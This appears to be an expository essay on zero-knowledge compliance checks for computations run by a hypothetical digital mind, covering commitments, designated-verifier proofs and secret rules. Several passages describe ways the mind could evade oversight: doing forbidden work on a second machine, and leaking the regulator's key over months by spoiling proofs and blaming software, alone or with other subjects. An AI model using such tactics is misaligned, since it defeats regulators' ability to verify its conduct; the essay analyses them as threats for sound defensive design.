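# Public and Secret Rules in Cryptographic Compliance Checks on Computation

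## What a cryptographic compliance check is, and what it can hide

A cryptographic compliance check lets whoever runs a computation prove that the run obeyed a rule without showing anyone the record of the run. It relies on the zero-knowledge proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. Blockchains have driven much of its practical use, but the UN's handbook on privacy-preserving computation (2023) also lists uses in auditing. For example, a company could prove that it paid its taxes, or an airline that it maintained an aircraft properly, while keeping the books and maintenance logs private.

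Suppose now that the computation is a digital mind, which *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, defined as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. The mind runs on hardware rented from a data centre, in a country that forbids certain computations. The lease requires the mind to attach to each day's run a proof that the run broke no rule. Everything the mind thought and wrote that day passed through the machine, so it has at least as much reason to keep the record private as a person has to keep a diary private, but the regulator wants more evidence of compliance than the mind's word.

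No such regime for minds exists. Nobody has established that any present system is a digital mind, and the legal groundwork is missing too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the challenges of very rapid AI progress, notes that digital people will by default have no legally protected rights, and that almost nobody has tried to work out what protections could look like. However, cryptographers have already built several of the parts such a regime would need.

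### One check, step by step

The rule has to be exact, so it is written as a function P, called a *predicate*, that takes the record of a computation and returns either "forbidden" or "permitted". This record, called the *trace* and written τ, contains everything the computation did, step by step. The *subject* is the party whose computation is being checked, in this case the mind. The *regulator* is the body that sets or holds the predicate and acts on the result.

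A predicate is much narrower than a law. In *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, a report for the Computing Research Association, Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026) argue that executable rules suit requirements that are well specified and measurable, and they treat the legal text as authoritative over any coded version. "Train no dangerous models" becomes a predicate only once somebody defines "dangerous" in terms of what a trace contains. Rules that depend on a human reviewer's opinion face another obstacle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves, in a standard idealised model of cryptography, that no zero-knowledge proofs cover every computation that consults an outside source such as human judgment or the web. This obstacle disappears if the source cryptographically signs each answer, so a predicate can take a reviewer's opinion as a signed input.

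The subject also needs a way to fix the trace τ without revealing it. A *commitment* is a short value, c = Com(τ; r), that the subject computes from the trace and a random number r. It must be hiding, meaning c reveals nothing about τ, and binding, meaning the subject cannot later produce a different trace that matches c. One day's check then goes as follows.

1. The subject computes c from the day's trace and sends it to the regulator. It keeps τ and r.
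2. The subject evaluates the predicate on the trace. If P(τ) comes out as "forbidden", it has no true claim of compliance to prove.
3. If P(τ) comes out as "permitted", the subject constructs a proof π of this statement: there is a trace τ and a number r, known to the subject, such that Com(τ; r) = c, each step of τ follows correctly from the step before, and P(τ) = permitted.
4. The verifier, who may be the regulator or somebody else, takes c, P and π and runs a short test that accepts or rejects.

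Nearly all the work is in step 3. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this step for neural networks. The prover rewrites the whole computation as equations over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. A matrix multiplication becomes many multiply-and-add equations, and functions that are hard to express in arithmetic become lookups in a table of valid input-output pairs. The prover then shows that it knows values for all the intermediate quantities that together satisfy every equation, without disclosing those values.

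A *zero-knowledge proof* has three properties, which the UN handbook sets out. Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest subject's proof of a true statement. Soundness means that the verifier rejects any proof of a false statement, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the data behind the statement except that the statement is true.

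The result of a check is the *verdict*, permitted or forbidden. In the simple scheme above, the only sign of a "forbidden" verdict is a missing or failed proof. An outside observer therefore can't distinguish a mind that broke the rule from one that followed it but whose proving software crashed. The regime's designers have to decide how to treat a missing proof.

The commitment must also come before the verifier's questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which a model's provider first commits to the training data and the model's weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for any function of the data and weights. A regulator could likewise check an old trace against a new predicate, as long as the subject still holds the trace.

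A sound proof establishes a claim only about the data the prover committed to. *PoCoFL* describes a framework in which participants, such as hospitals, prove that their contributions to a shared model follow agreed policies. George, Mishra and Abidin (2026) state there that a participant proves a property of the data it committed to, and that the proof does not show the data to be genuine. The mind could similarly commit to the trace of a day of permitted work and do the forbidden work on a second rented machine. To rule this out, somebody has to account for the machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses "compute accounting", in which data centre operators keep a register of workloads and show that a large enough share of the available chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. Without a measure of this kind, a valid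 proof about one trace is little evidence of what the mind did that day.

### A threshold rule and a list rule

Two rules will serve as examples. The first, the *threshold rule*, allows the mind at most T operations on training another model. If N(τ) is the number of such operations in the trace τ, the predicate returns "forbidden" when N(τ) > T and "permitted" otherwise. A proof of compliance shows that the count is at most T without revealing the count.

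Rules of this form have already been proposed for AI developers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for verifying them, four of which name compute thresholds. Their strict limits on total training compute, above which training is prohibited, range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, so the proposed values of T differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

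Counting the total computation is harder than comparing it with the threshold T. A mind could stay under T every day and still train a very large model over a year, so each day's trace has to start from the total that the previous day's commitment fixed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sketches how hardware might keep this count. A processor would attach to each intermediate result a verifiable "receipt" for the operations that went into it. An auditor would then trace the receipts back to the random starting point and add them up, taking some care not to count the same work twice.

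The *list rule* forbids the mind to produce any design that matches an entry on a list L of hazardous designs. "Matches" needs a careful definition, because a trivial change to a design would defeat a naive comparison. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes SecureDNA, a system that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a database of hazards. Their software cuts each order into short windows (30 or 42 base pairs of DNA, or 20 amino acids of the corresponding protein) and looks for exact matches only. To catch altered versions, they compute variants of some of the hazards that would probably still work and put these on the list in advance. On 67 million base pairs of real orders they found no random false alarms; every gene that the system would have denied was closely related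 to the hazard it matched. This result does not measure how many disguised hazards would get through.

The rules also differ in what can be kept secret. The public may know the form of a threshold rule and lack only one number, while a list rule may have thousands of secret entries, each hazardous in itself.

### A hidden system checked against an open rule

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example of checking a hidden computation against a public rule. Model checking is an established engineering method for proving that a system meets a specification in every possible run. Normally the verifier has to see the system. In this version, the system's initial states and transitions (which state can follow which) stay secret, while the specification, a certificate of correctness and a commitment to the system are public.

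One test case is the handshake by which two computers open a connection. The specification requires that the computer that starts the handshake never waits forever. The certificate is a function that gives each state a number. The number must not rise on any transition, and it must fall with every step spent waiting. Since it cannot fall below zero, the waiting has to end.

The prover and verifier can each use this public function to list every possible transition that would break the pattern. The prover must then show that the secret system contains none of them. To do so, it encodes the system's transitions as a polynomial that equals 1 at points representing transitions the system has and 0 at points representing those it lacks. It commits to the polynomial and proves that it equals 0 at the point for every listed transition. The verifier does not learn which of the harmless transitions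 the system has.

This claim is stronger than the mind's daily proof because it covers every possible execution rather than just one. It is also far smaller in scale. Within a two-hour limit, the general version of the prototype handled systems of about 4,000 states (2^12), and a version restricted to simple linear rules reached about 2 million (2^21). Berrang and colleagues warn that if the public specification or certificate fits only one possible system, anyone can reconstruct that system, however good the cryptography. Similarly, a predicate about a mind that is so detailed that only one trace could satisfy it would expose that trace.

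For large neural networks, the obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needs just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over its input, and another that takes two to four minutes to prove a single fine-tuning step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a day of fine-tuning would take nearly three years to prove on the same hardware. Checking the finished proof takes milliseconds to seconds. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, accordingly puts zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs under "Requires R&D" and finds that none of the four vendors it examined offers them. This may change quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim that it can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens (roughly, word fragments)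 per second, though the claim comes from a blog post without peer review.

### What a regime can hide, and from whom

The check is meant to hide the trace. A regime can also hide the predicate or restrict who can check the proof, and it can make these two choices separately. A *public predicate* is one whose exact text or code anyone can read, and a *secret predicate* is one that the regulator withholds from somebody. A *publicly verifiable proof* is one that anyone can check with published information, whereas a *designated-verifier proof* can convince only the holder of a particular secret key.

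A rule can be secret from some parties and known to others. For example, a regulator might tell the mind the value of T in confidence and keep it from the public. The four steps then work unchanged for a verifier who also knows T. The mind can plan around the rule and dispute it, but outsiders cannot judge whether the rule is decent.

Hiding the predicate from the subject is a bigger change, because the subject needs the predicate to evaluate it in step 2. The UN handbook notes that in an ordinary zero-knowledge proof the prover learns any input the verifier contributes, and that protecting this input requires additional cryptography that makes the process substantially less efficient.

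Even the party that does the checking may not know what it is checking for. In SecureDNA, the database server compares scrambled fragments of an order with scrambled entries, and its operator need not know what any of the hazards are. By design, no one holds the full list in readable form. Baum and colleagues give two reasons for this secrecy. Someone who knew the criteria could evade the screening, and publishing a list of emerging threats would lend those threats credibility. SecureDNA issues a signed, timestamped record that a screening took place, which is useful evidence but not a zero-knowledge proof.

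The public can verify some facts about a list that stays secret. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) studies systems that compare users' images with a list of digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. The users do not see the list, and the service does not see images that fail to match. Apple proposed such a system for iCloud Photos in 2021 and drew heavy criticism over security, privacy and free expression. The paper presents protocols that let the public verify that outside groups approved the list and that particular lawful content is not on it.

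*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) uses the remaining combination, a public rule with restricted checking. The rule is that two circuits compute the same function, but only a verifier who holds a secret key can check the proof.

| | Anyone can verify | Only a designated party can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Public predicate | Berrang and colleagues: a hidden system meets a published specification | *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*: two circuits compute the same function |
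| Secret predicate | Scheffler and colleagues: the public checks facts about a hidden list of images | Apple's 2021 proposal: the service alone detects matches with a hidden list |

The examples in the bottom row fit less well than those in the top row. The protocols of Scheffler and colleagues let the public verify that the list has certain properties, but not that a given user complied with it. Apple's design was a matching procedure run for the service's benefit, and it gave the user no proof of compliance to hand over. A mind that had to prove it obeyed a hidden rule, in a way any outsider could check, would need more than either provides.

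The central trade-off is in the choice of row. If the regulator publishes the predicate, outsiders can scrutinise it, and those subject to it know the rule and have grounds to appeal, but would-be violators also learn exactly where the boundary is. If the regulator keeps the predicate secret, violators have to guess what it is, but so do people who want to obey the rule or object to it.

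## Proofs anyone can check and proofs only one party can check

The test at the end of each day's check comes in two kinds. In a publicly verifiable system it has the form Verify(pp, x, π), where pp is the set of public parameters, x is the statement (the commitment c together with the predicate P), and π is the proof. All the inputs are public, so a court clerk who reruns the test ten years later gets the same answer as the regulator. In a designated-verifier system the test usually has a fourth input, Verify(pp, k, x, π), and only the regulator holds the key k. Soundness, the guarantee that false statements fail, then holds only against provers who don't know k.

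The predicate can be public or secret with either kind of proof. P is part of x, and a regulator that wants to hide P can replace it with a commitment to P without changing the rest of the test. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) propose audits of this kind for government agencies, in which anyone can verify that an agency's records obey the rules while both the records and the rules stay hidden. The proofs of circuit equivalence in the earlier table are the reverse case.

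### Two meanings of "designated verifier"

Cryptographers use the term for two different properties. One is *non-transferability*, which means that the proof convinces the verifier, but the verifier can't use it to convince anyone else, even by handing over everything it has. The other is that checking the proof requires a secret key k, and a prover who learns k can cheat. Below, *secret-key proofs* means proofs with the second property.

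A system can have one property without the other. The original 1996 construction, described next, is non-transferable, but anyone can run its test. *Efficient Designated Verifier Signatures* (Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch, 2003) claims to improve on it by preventing others from checking a signature without the verifier's help. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Wright, Abadi and Puthoor, 2026) restricts checking to recipients who enrolled in advance and received secret key material. But any two honest recipients reach the same conclusion about a signature, so it is transferable within the group, though useless to anyone outside it.

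Sending a publicly verifiable proof to the regulator over an encrypted line does not make the regulator the only party who can check it or be convinced by it, because anyone who later obtains the file can do the same.

### A proof the regulator could have forged

Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo (1996) wrote *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* with cases such as voting in mind. A voter wants proof that the voting centre counted her vote, but if she can show this proof to others, an armed coercer can demand to see it. Making the proof a live exchange doesn't solve the problem, because in earlier schemes several hidden verifiers could choose the questions jointly and all be convinced by a single exchange.

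The solution is for the mind to prove "today's run was permitted, or I know the regulator's secret key" instead of just "today's run was permitted". The regulator knows that it has told nobody its key, so the second half must be false and the first half true. A journalist who gets hold of the same proof can't reason this way, because the regulator knows its own key and could have made the proof itself even if the run wasn't permitted. Giving the journalist the key doesn't help, because the regulator may have forged the proof beforehand.

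This works only if the regulator can cheat and nobody else can. Jakobsson and colleagues give the regulator this ability with a *trapdoor commitment*. The regulator has a secret key k and a public key y = g^k mod p, where p is a large prime and g a fixed number. To commit to a value w, the subject picks a random u and computes C = g^w · y^u mod p. Since y = g^k, the total exponent of g is w + ku. Anyone who knows k can swap w for another value and adjust u so the total stays the same.

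For example, let p = 23, g = 2 and k = 3, so y = 8. Committing to w = 4 with u = 5 gives the exponent 4 + 15 = 19, and C = 2^19 mod 23 = 3. The regulator can later open the same C as a commitment to w = 7 with u = 4, because 7 + 12 is also 19. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a subject who doesn't know k cannot feasibly find a second opening.

The 1996 paper works out the whole proof for a simple claim, that a signature is genuine. The subject has a secret number a and publishes A = g^a. Its signature on a message m is s = m^a (both modulo p). The subject has to show that it used the same a to compute both A and s.

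1. The subject picks random numbers w, u and t, and computes C = g^w · y^u, G = g^t and M = m^t.
2. It feeds C, G and M into a hash function, which returns an unpredictable number h.
3. It computes d = t + a(h + w) and sends w, u, G, M and d.
4. The verifier recomputes C and h, and accepts if g^d = G · A^(h+w) and m^d = M · s^(h+w).

The sum h + w is a random challenge that the subject has to answer. The subject can't control it, because it fixed w inside C before it learned h, but the regulator can. The regulator chooses the sum and d first, works out G and M to fit, and computes h. Then it uses k to open C to the w that gives the chosen sum. This forgery passes step 4 even if the signature is bogus, and nobody can tell from the numbers who made it. Anyone can run step 4, since it uses only public values, but a pass is evidence only to the regulator. For a whole day's trace, the subject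 can get the same effect from a general-purpose proof system by adding "or I know the k behind y" to the statement it proves.

The protection depends on what outsiders believe about the regulator. Someone who is sure that the regulator would never forge a proof will find a genuine one convincing, and many people may trust a public authority that much. Jakobsson and colleagues define a stronger version for verifiers with a reputation for honesty, in which the subject encrypts the proof so that outsiders can't distinguish it from random numbers.

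A regulator might also avoid knowing its own key by generating it together with a foreign ally, with each keeping half. The regulator can then no longer forge a proof alone, so a genuine proof convinces the ally as well. The suggested defence is a registrar that makes every verifier prove that it knows its key while it can communicate with nobody else, for example through a smart card. The mind then has to trust the registrar.

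The mind also must not sign its submission in the ordinary way. The regulator can forge the proof but not the mind's signature, so a signed proof would convince everyone.

### Answers that leak the verification key

With secret-key proofs, the regulator's decision to accept or reject depends on k, so the sender may learn something about k from each decision. Cryptographers call this the verifier rejection problem.

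In one simple construction, k amounts to a string of, say, 128 secret bits. For each bit, the subject prepares two answers, one for each value the bit could have, and encrypts them under two different public keys. The regulator can decrypt only the answer that matches its secret bit. It decrypts those 128 answers and accepts if all of them are right. A subject with a false claim can prepare at most one right answer in each pair, so it must guess all 128 bits correctly to be accepted.

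Suppose the mind obeys the rule for 128 days but spoils one answer in an otherwise valid proof each day. On the first day it spoils the answer for "bit 1 is 0". If the regulator accepts the proof, it must have opened the other answer, so the bit is 1. If it rejects the proof, the bit is 0. After 128 days the mind has the whole key and can prove anything. About half of its proofs will have failed, which a strict regulator would notice. But the mind could spread the spoiled proofs over several years and blame the failures on its software, or split the work with other subjects that report to the same regulator.

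A *reusable* system stays sound no matter how many times provers learn whether a proof was accepted. *Efficient Designated-Verifier Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge* (Chaidos and Couteau, 2017) achieves this for a class of algebraic statements, such as relations between encrypted values. Checking an arbitrary predicate requires a system for general statements. *Reusable Designated-Verifier NIZKs for all NP from CDH* (Quach, Rothblum and Wichs, 2019) constructs a reusable one from the computational Diffie-Hellman assumption, which says that nobody can feasibly compute g^(ab) from g^a and g^b alone. Previously, every assumption known to give a general reusable system also gave a publicly verifiable one. *New Constructions of Reusable Designated-Verifier NIZKs* (Lombardi, Quach and colleagues, 2019) also addresses how to build general reusable systems from assumptions not known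 to give publicly verifiable ones.

The repair makes the regulator's answers predictable. In the system of Quach and colleagues, a short commitment fixes a long series of random bits, and the prover reveals some of these bits with a certificate for each. The prover can compute the one correct certificate for a genuine bit, but the correct certificate for a false bit depends on the regulator's key, and the prover has only a negligible chance of guessing it. The prover therefore knows before it sends anything whether the regulator will accept, so it learns almost nothing from the answer.

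In the basic model, a trusted third party generates k and gives it to the verifier. A regulator that generated its own key might deliberately choose a faulty one so that each proof leaked part of the trace. To prevent this, Quach and colleagues give a version that remains zero-knowledge even if the verifier picks its key maliciously. It requires a stronger assumption and still needs a public random string that nobody has rigged. Neither version stops verdicts from gradually revealing a secret predicate.

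### What restricted checking buys

The main attraction of secret-key proofs is speed. The publicly verifiable systems common on blockchains produce small proofs that are quick to check, but the prover's work can become prohibitive for computations with billions of steps. *Feta* (Baum, Jadoul and colleagues, 2022) compares several systems on one small task, proving knowledge of an input that the standard hash function SHA-256 turns into a given output. The circuit for this task has 22,573 AND gates.

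| System | Who can check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ligero | Anyone | Over 100 ms |
| Limbo | Anyone | 50 ms |
| Feta | Five verifiers together | About 7 ms to prove after setup, 10 to 15 ms to check |
| Mac'n'Cheese and QuickSilver | One key holder | About 3 ms |

The comparison is rough because Ligero ran on weaker machines and the last row is estimated from a speed of about 7 million gates per second. The Feta proof is 8 kilobytes, not counting the setup, compared with 42 for Limbo and hundreds for Ligero. A secret-key proof can also be very short. *Lattice-Based Zk-SNARKs from Square Span Programs* (Gennaro, Minelli and colleagues, 2018) describes one that consists of five encoded numbers and should withstand quantum computers.

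According to the table, giving up public checking makes proofs roughly 17 times faster (from 50 ms to 3 ms). That speedup wouldn't be enough for the biggest models, where *Beyond Training* puts the cost "orders of magnitude" beyond what is commercially viable.

The choice may also become less stark, because cryptographers have found ways to make some secret-key proofs public. In the fast systems in the last row, roughly speaking, the prover draws a straight line for each secret value, with that value as its slope and a random starting height. The verifier learns the height of every line at one secret position, Δ. To change a value later, the prover would need a line with a different slope that still passes through the verifier's point, and it can't find one without knowing Δ.

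However, Δ only has to be secret until the prover has fixed its lines, as Baum (2024) points out in slides on a technique called VOLE-in-the-head. The prover can commit to the lines by itself and then use a hash function to pick Δ. It then reveals the heights at Δ, and anyone can check the proof. The prover has to choose this method when it makes the proof, so outsiders can't verify an old secret-key proof even if the regulator publishes it. The proof also grows by about one number for every multiplication in the computation, so a proof covering a full day of a mind's activity would be enormous.

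### Who ends up able to check whom

If anyone can check the proofs, the regulator can't easily lie about them. A court can repeat the check, and so can a journalist who suspects the regulator is lenient with a large company. Rival states that have signed an agreement on AI development can check each other's proofs without trusting each other's officials.

But proofs that anyone can check also leave a permanent record that anyone can copy. The proofs don't reveal the trace, but the record shows which predicate the mind had to satisfy and on which days it delivered or missed a proof. A landlord could refuse it a lease over three missed proofs, even if a software crash caused them. Future codebreakers could also attack the record. Wright and colleagues note that most deployed signatures rest on hardness assumptions that may weaken as algorithms and hardware improve. The same is true of many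 commitments. If the secrecy of the trace depends on such an assumption, somebody may be able to open today's commitments in thirty years. Goldwasser and Park's design avoids this risk because its privacy doesn't depend on limits on the attacker's computing power.

Designated proofs spare the subject most of this exposure, but they make the regulator the only judge of whether a proof is valid. The regulator can reject a valid proof from a subject it dislikes or accept an invalid one from a subject it favours. Wrongful acceptance is harder to discover because neither party has any reason to complain. With the 1996 construction, a corrupt regulator could even fill a favoured company's file with forged proofs that pass every test an auditor might run.

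### A disputed proof

Suppose the mind sends its proof at 11 p.m. on day 40. The next morning the regulator records that no valid proof arrived and has the data centre suspend the lease. The mind goes to court (whether it has a right to is a question of due process). The regulator's record may mean that nothing arrived, or that something arrived and failed the test.

If the proof is publicly verifiable and the mind posted it to a public board, the court checks when it was posted, runs the test, and gets an answer within seconds.

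If π is a secret-key proof, the mind can show it to the court, but the court can't test it without k. The court could order the regulator to hand over k, but it would have to confirm that this is the real key, and the regulator would need a new one afterwards, since anyone who learned k could forge proofs. The regulator could instead prove in zero knowledge that the key behind its published parameters rejects π. This has a precedent in the signatures that Jakobsson and colleagues work with, where the signer can run a "disavowal" protocol to show that a signature is not genuine. Either way, the court learns whether π is valid, but not whether the mind sent it on day 40.

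With the 1996 construction, the mind is in a better position than the term "non-transferable" suggests, because the court can run the test itself. If π passes, either the run was permitted or whoever made π knew the regulator's key. A regulator that is fighting the mind in court is unlikely to have helped it forge a proof, so to dispute π it would have to argue that an employee leaked the key. The construction stops the regulator from passing the proof on but gives much weaker protection against the mind doing so, which is probably what the mind would want. Here too, the mind can't show when it made the proof or whether it sent it.

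**Signed receipts.** The regulator could sign a record of each submission, with the time and the verdict, much as SecureDNA does for its screenings. An "accepted" receipt would end the dispute. But a regulator willing to deny receiving a proof will also withhold the receipt, and the court can't tell whether the regulator withheld it or the mind never sent the proof. The mind can protect itself by registering a hash of each submission with an independent timestamping service before the deadline. This shows that the proof existed in time, but it shows delivery only if the law treats registering the hash as delivery, which seems a sensible rule.

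An ordinary signed receipt is also transferable, so it creates the kind of record that the designated proof avoided. The signatures of Wright and colleagues might be a compromise. A quorum of officials would sign each receipt, so one corrupt official could not forge a receipt, or block one if the quorum is smaller than the whole group. Only enrolled bodies such as courts could check the receipt. The scheme is fast enough even on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, where signing took each signer at most about a quarter of a second and checking took at most about two seconds. However, the key material typically works only once, so a daily receipt would need a steady supply of new keys.

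**The court as a second verifier.** Jakobsson and colleagues address one proof to several verifiers by multiplying their public keys together, so that forging a proof takes all of the secret keys. The proof convinces both the regulator and the court because each knows it hasn't given away its own key, but outsiders can't rule out that the two forged it together. In *Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures*, Damgård, Haagh and colleagues study the corresponding problem for group chats, whose members should be able to verify who sent a message without leaving a record that convinces outsiders.

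The court would then have its own dated copy of every proof, but it would have to run a registry for material that almost never leads to a case, and it would become part of the monitoring it is supposed to judge. A less burdensome arrangement is for the mind to keep the trace and the random number behind its commitment, and to make a new proof for the court only if a dispute arises. This works if someone can confirm that the commitment c dates from day 40. But the mind then has to store every trace for as long as anyone might bring a case, and stored traces can leak or become the target of a search warrant.

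**Threshold verification.** The regime could also divide the regulator's role among several bodies. In Baum and colleagues' design, the verifiers first create shares of random numbers that the prover knows but no small group of verifiers can reconstruct. After everyone has checked that the shares are consistent, the prover uses these numbers to mask its secret data and broadcasts the result. The verifiers then test the proof together on their shares. If the proof is valid, the honest verifiers either accept it or all identify the same corrupt verifiers that interfered, so a single body can't suppress a valid proof without being identified. The public can take the group's joint verdict as a guarantee only if it trusts the group, because it can't check the proof itself.

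The fast version works if fewer than a quarter of the verifiers are corrupt, so guarding against one dishonest body takes five verifiers. A slower version works if fewer than a third are corrupt and would need four. Adding verifiers adds little computing time. For a circuit of a million gates, five verifiers took 90 milliseconds to check a proof, and a hundred verifiers, of whom 20 could be corrupt, took 219.

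Splitting the check among several bodies protects privacy less well than giving a lone regulator an ordinary zero-knowledge proof. With five bodies and protection against only one, any two can combine their shares, reconstruct the random numbers and read the mind's trace for the day, which the lone regulator could never do. If the same government appoints all five bodies, the mind may well be safer with a single regulator.

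The protocol in Duan, Yi and Chen (2026), *Efficient 1-Round MVZK for Dishonest Majority with Superior Online Overhead*, tolerates much more corruption. The prover sends one message to all n verifiers, and an honest verifier can rely on its own result even if the other n − 1 conspire with the prover. On circuits of 10,000 gates, proving was 9 times faster and checking 47 times faster than with the best earlier protocol of this type. The protocol protects an honest verifier from being fooled, but it doesn't help a court very much. If four bodies report that the mind's proof failed and the fifth reports that it passed, the court can't simply go with the majority, because the protocol allows for a corrupt majority.

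## Proving compliance with a rule that is kept secret

A mind can obey a rule it has never seen, but it cannot prove this with the four-step check, because step 2 requires it to run the predicate on its own trace. A small change to the ordinary proof is enough if one party knows both the rule and the trace. If only the mind knows the trace and only the regulator knows the rule, neither can construct the proof alone, so they have to compute the verdict together.

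### When the prover knows the rule

Suppose the regulator reveals the threshold T only to the mind. The regulator publishes a commitment to the predicate, c_P = Com(P; s), where s is a random number, and gives the mind P and s. Besides the usual conditions on the trace, the mind proves that it knows a P and an s such that Com(P; s) = c_P and P(τ) = permitted. A landlord who checks this proof learns that the run obeyed the rule committed to in c_P, but nothing else about the rule. The regulator must make the commitment, because a mind that made its own could commit to a rule that permits everything.

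*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) applies the same technique to the party that owns the rule. A tax authority may want to hide the signs that trigger an audit, but a taxpayer audited under a hidden rule may wonder whether an official singled her out. The paper argues that agencies should be able to prove "procedural regularity", which means that the agency applied the same rule to everyone and fixed the rule before it knew whom it would be deciding about.

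The agency makes three commitments: A to its policy, B to the data about one person, and C to the decision in that person's case. It publishes A first, somewhere that establishes the date, such as a newspaper or the US government's Federal Register. For each decision it then publishes B and C, with a zero-knowledge proof that applying the policy in A to the data in B gives the decision in C. Anyone can check the proof and, if the agency uses the same A in every case, see that it applied one policy throughout. If somebody challenges a decision, a court can order the agency to open the commitments, and the agency can't substitute a different policy at that point.

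Without proofs, an agency could commit to gibberish, or lose the number that opens the commitment, and nobody would notice until a court asked. An agency that must provide proofs needs a real policy that matches A before it can announce its first decision.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a policy good. An agency that audits everyone whose surname begins with K could prove that it applies this rule consistently. However, Kroll and colleagues add that an agency can also prove some facts about the hidden policy itself, such as that it uses certain data only for certain purposes, or that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her gender had been different.

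Goldwasser and Park (2017) designed their audits under secret law with the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in mind, which a court applies behind closed doors. An agency commits to its records on a blockchain, which prevents it from back-dating entries, and publishes short zero-knowledge proofs about the records. It can also delete records in a way it can account for. In one variant, an entity pays a fee that depends on what its records contain, such as a fine for a violation, while the records stay private. A regime for minds could use this variant to fine a mind without revealing what it did.

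These proofs cover only what is recorded. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) design a related system for court-ordered surveillance, in which judges, police and technology companies all commit to what they do. They mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under their system, the police have to prove that each request for data follows from an order that a judge committed to, which a forger can't do. But the system can't check a phone tap that an official never logs. Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone can't force the log to match events. Similarly, a valid proof about one machine can't rule out the existence of a second.

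### A draft standard for software agents

*Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) applies the idea to software agents that spend money or run other programs on Ethereum, a blockchain that executes programs as well as recording payments. The proposal is a draft standard, ERC-8354, from July 2026. The paper compares it to a corporate expense card, where the card network applies fraud rules to every purchase without showing them to the cardholder or the shop.

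1. An operator writes a ruleset and records its hash in a public registry. Each new version gets its own entry, and the operator must not overwrite old ones.
2. An agent proposes an action, such as paying a certain amount to a certain address. The operator's policy engine, which runs outside the blockchain, receives the proposal. The agent never holds the rules.
3. The engine runs a fixed *interpreter*, a program that takes any ruleset and any action and works out whether the ruleset allows the action. It then constructs a proof that the ruleset matches the registered hash and that the interpreter reached this verdict on this action.
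4. A program on the blockchain, called the guard, checks that the action it is about to carry out is the one in the proof, and verifies the proof. If both checks pass, it marks the verdict as used and carries out the action.

The proof also fixes which agent the verdict covers, who may use it, and when it expires. Otherwise, someone watching the network could copy a valid verdict in transit and use it before the intended user does.

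The interpreter makes the rules easier to change. If the operator instead turned each ruleset into its own circuit, every change would produce a new verification key, and every blockchain that used the rules would need a new verifier. With an interpreter, the rules are data, so a weekly update changes only the registered hash. But each proof takes more computation, because the interpreter must handle any ruleset.

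The registered hash hides a ruleset only if nobody can guess the ruleset. Suppose outsiders know the exact form of a threshold rule and suspect that T is a power of ten between 10^20 and 10^30. They can hash all eleven candidates and see which matches. The draft therefore requires operators to add a long random string to any ruleset that is easy to guess.

A proven refusal gives one of three reasons: a rule forbade the action, no rule authorised it, or the engine couldn't evaluate the policy. This tells the verifier more than a missing proof does in the simple scheme. The agent can also show a proven refusal to its operator or an auditor.

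Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge that the proof shows only that the engine applied the registered ruleset faithfully, not that the ruleset is fair or even sensible. An operator whose only rule is "always allow" still gets proofs that verify. In a forum post of the same title, they add that an interpreter that ignores its rules and allows everything also produces proofs that verify. An operator can replace the interpreter later, which changes the meaning of every future verdict. The registry announces the replacement but not what changed.

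A refused agent also can't see why the engine refused it, so it can't tell a harsh rule applied correctly from a fair rule applied incorrectly. The paper accepts this as inherent in the design. As a remedy, it proposes that the operator show the ruleset to an auditor, who can check it against the hash registered at the time. It also encourages operators to publish who can demand the ruleset, on what grounds and how quickly. But the protocol can't force an operator to disclose anything, so this remedy will work only where a court or a contract requires disclosure.

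The rules aren't completely secret either. The forum post warns that the time the engine takes to produce a proof may depend on which rule fired, the leak its authors feel least confident about. The post had received no outside reviews when it went up.

For a mind, the biggest problem is that the policy engine sees the action. The draft hides the rules from the agent and the public but hides nothing from the operator, and a permitted action then appears on a public blockchain. That may be tolerable for payments, but a mind that used this design would have to give the regulator its whole trace every day.

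### When neither side can see the other's secret

In the harder case, the mind has the trace τ, the regulator has the predicate P, and they want to compute P(τ) without revealing anything else. Cryptographers call this problem *private function evaluation*.

The standard solution starts by turning the rule into data. A *universal circuit* U takes a description of any circuit up to a certain size and an input for it, and returns that circuit's output, so U(P, τ) = P(τ). It does the same job as the interpreter in ERC-8354. Since U is public, the two sides now need to compute a public function to which each contributes one secret input. *Garbled circuits*, which Andrew Yao developed in the 1980s, can do this.

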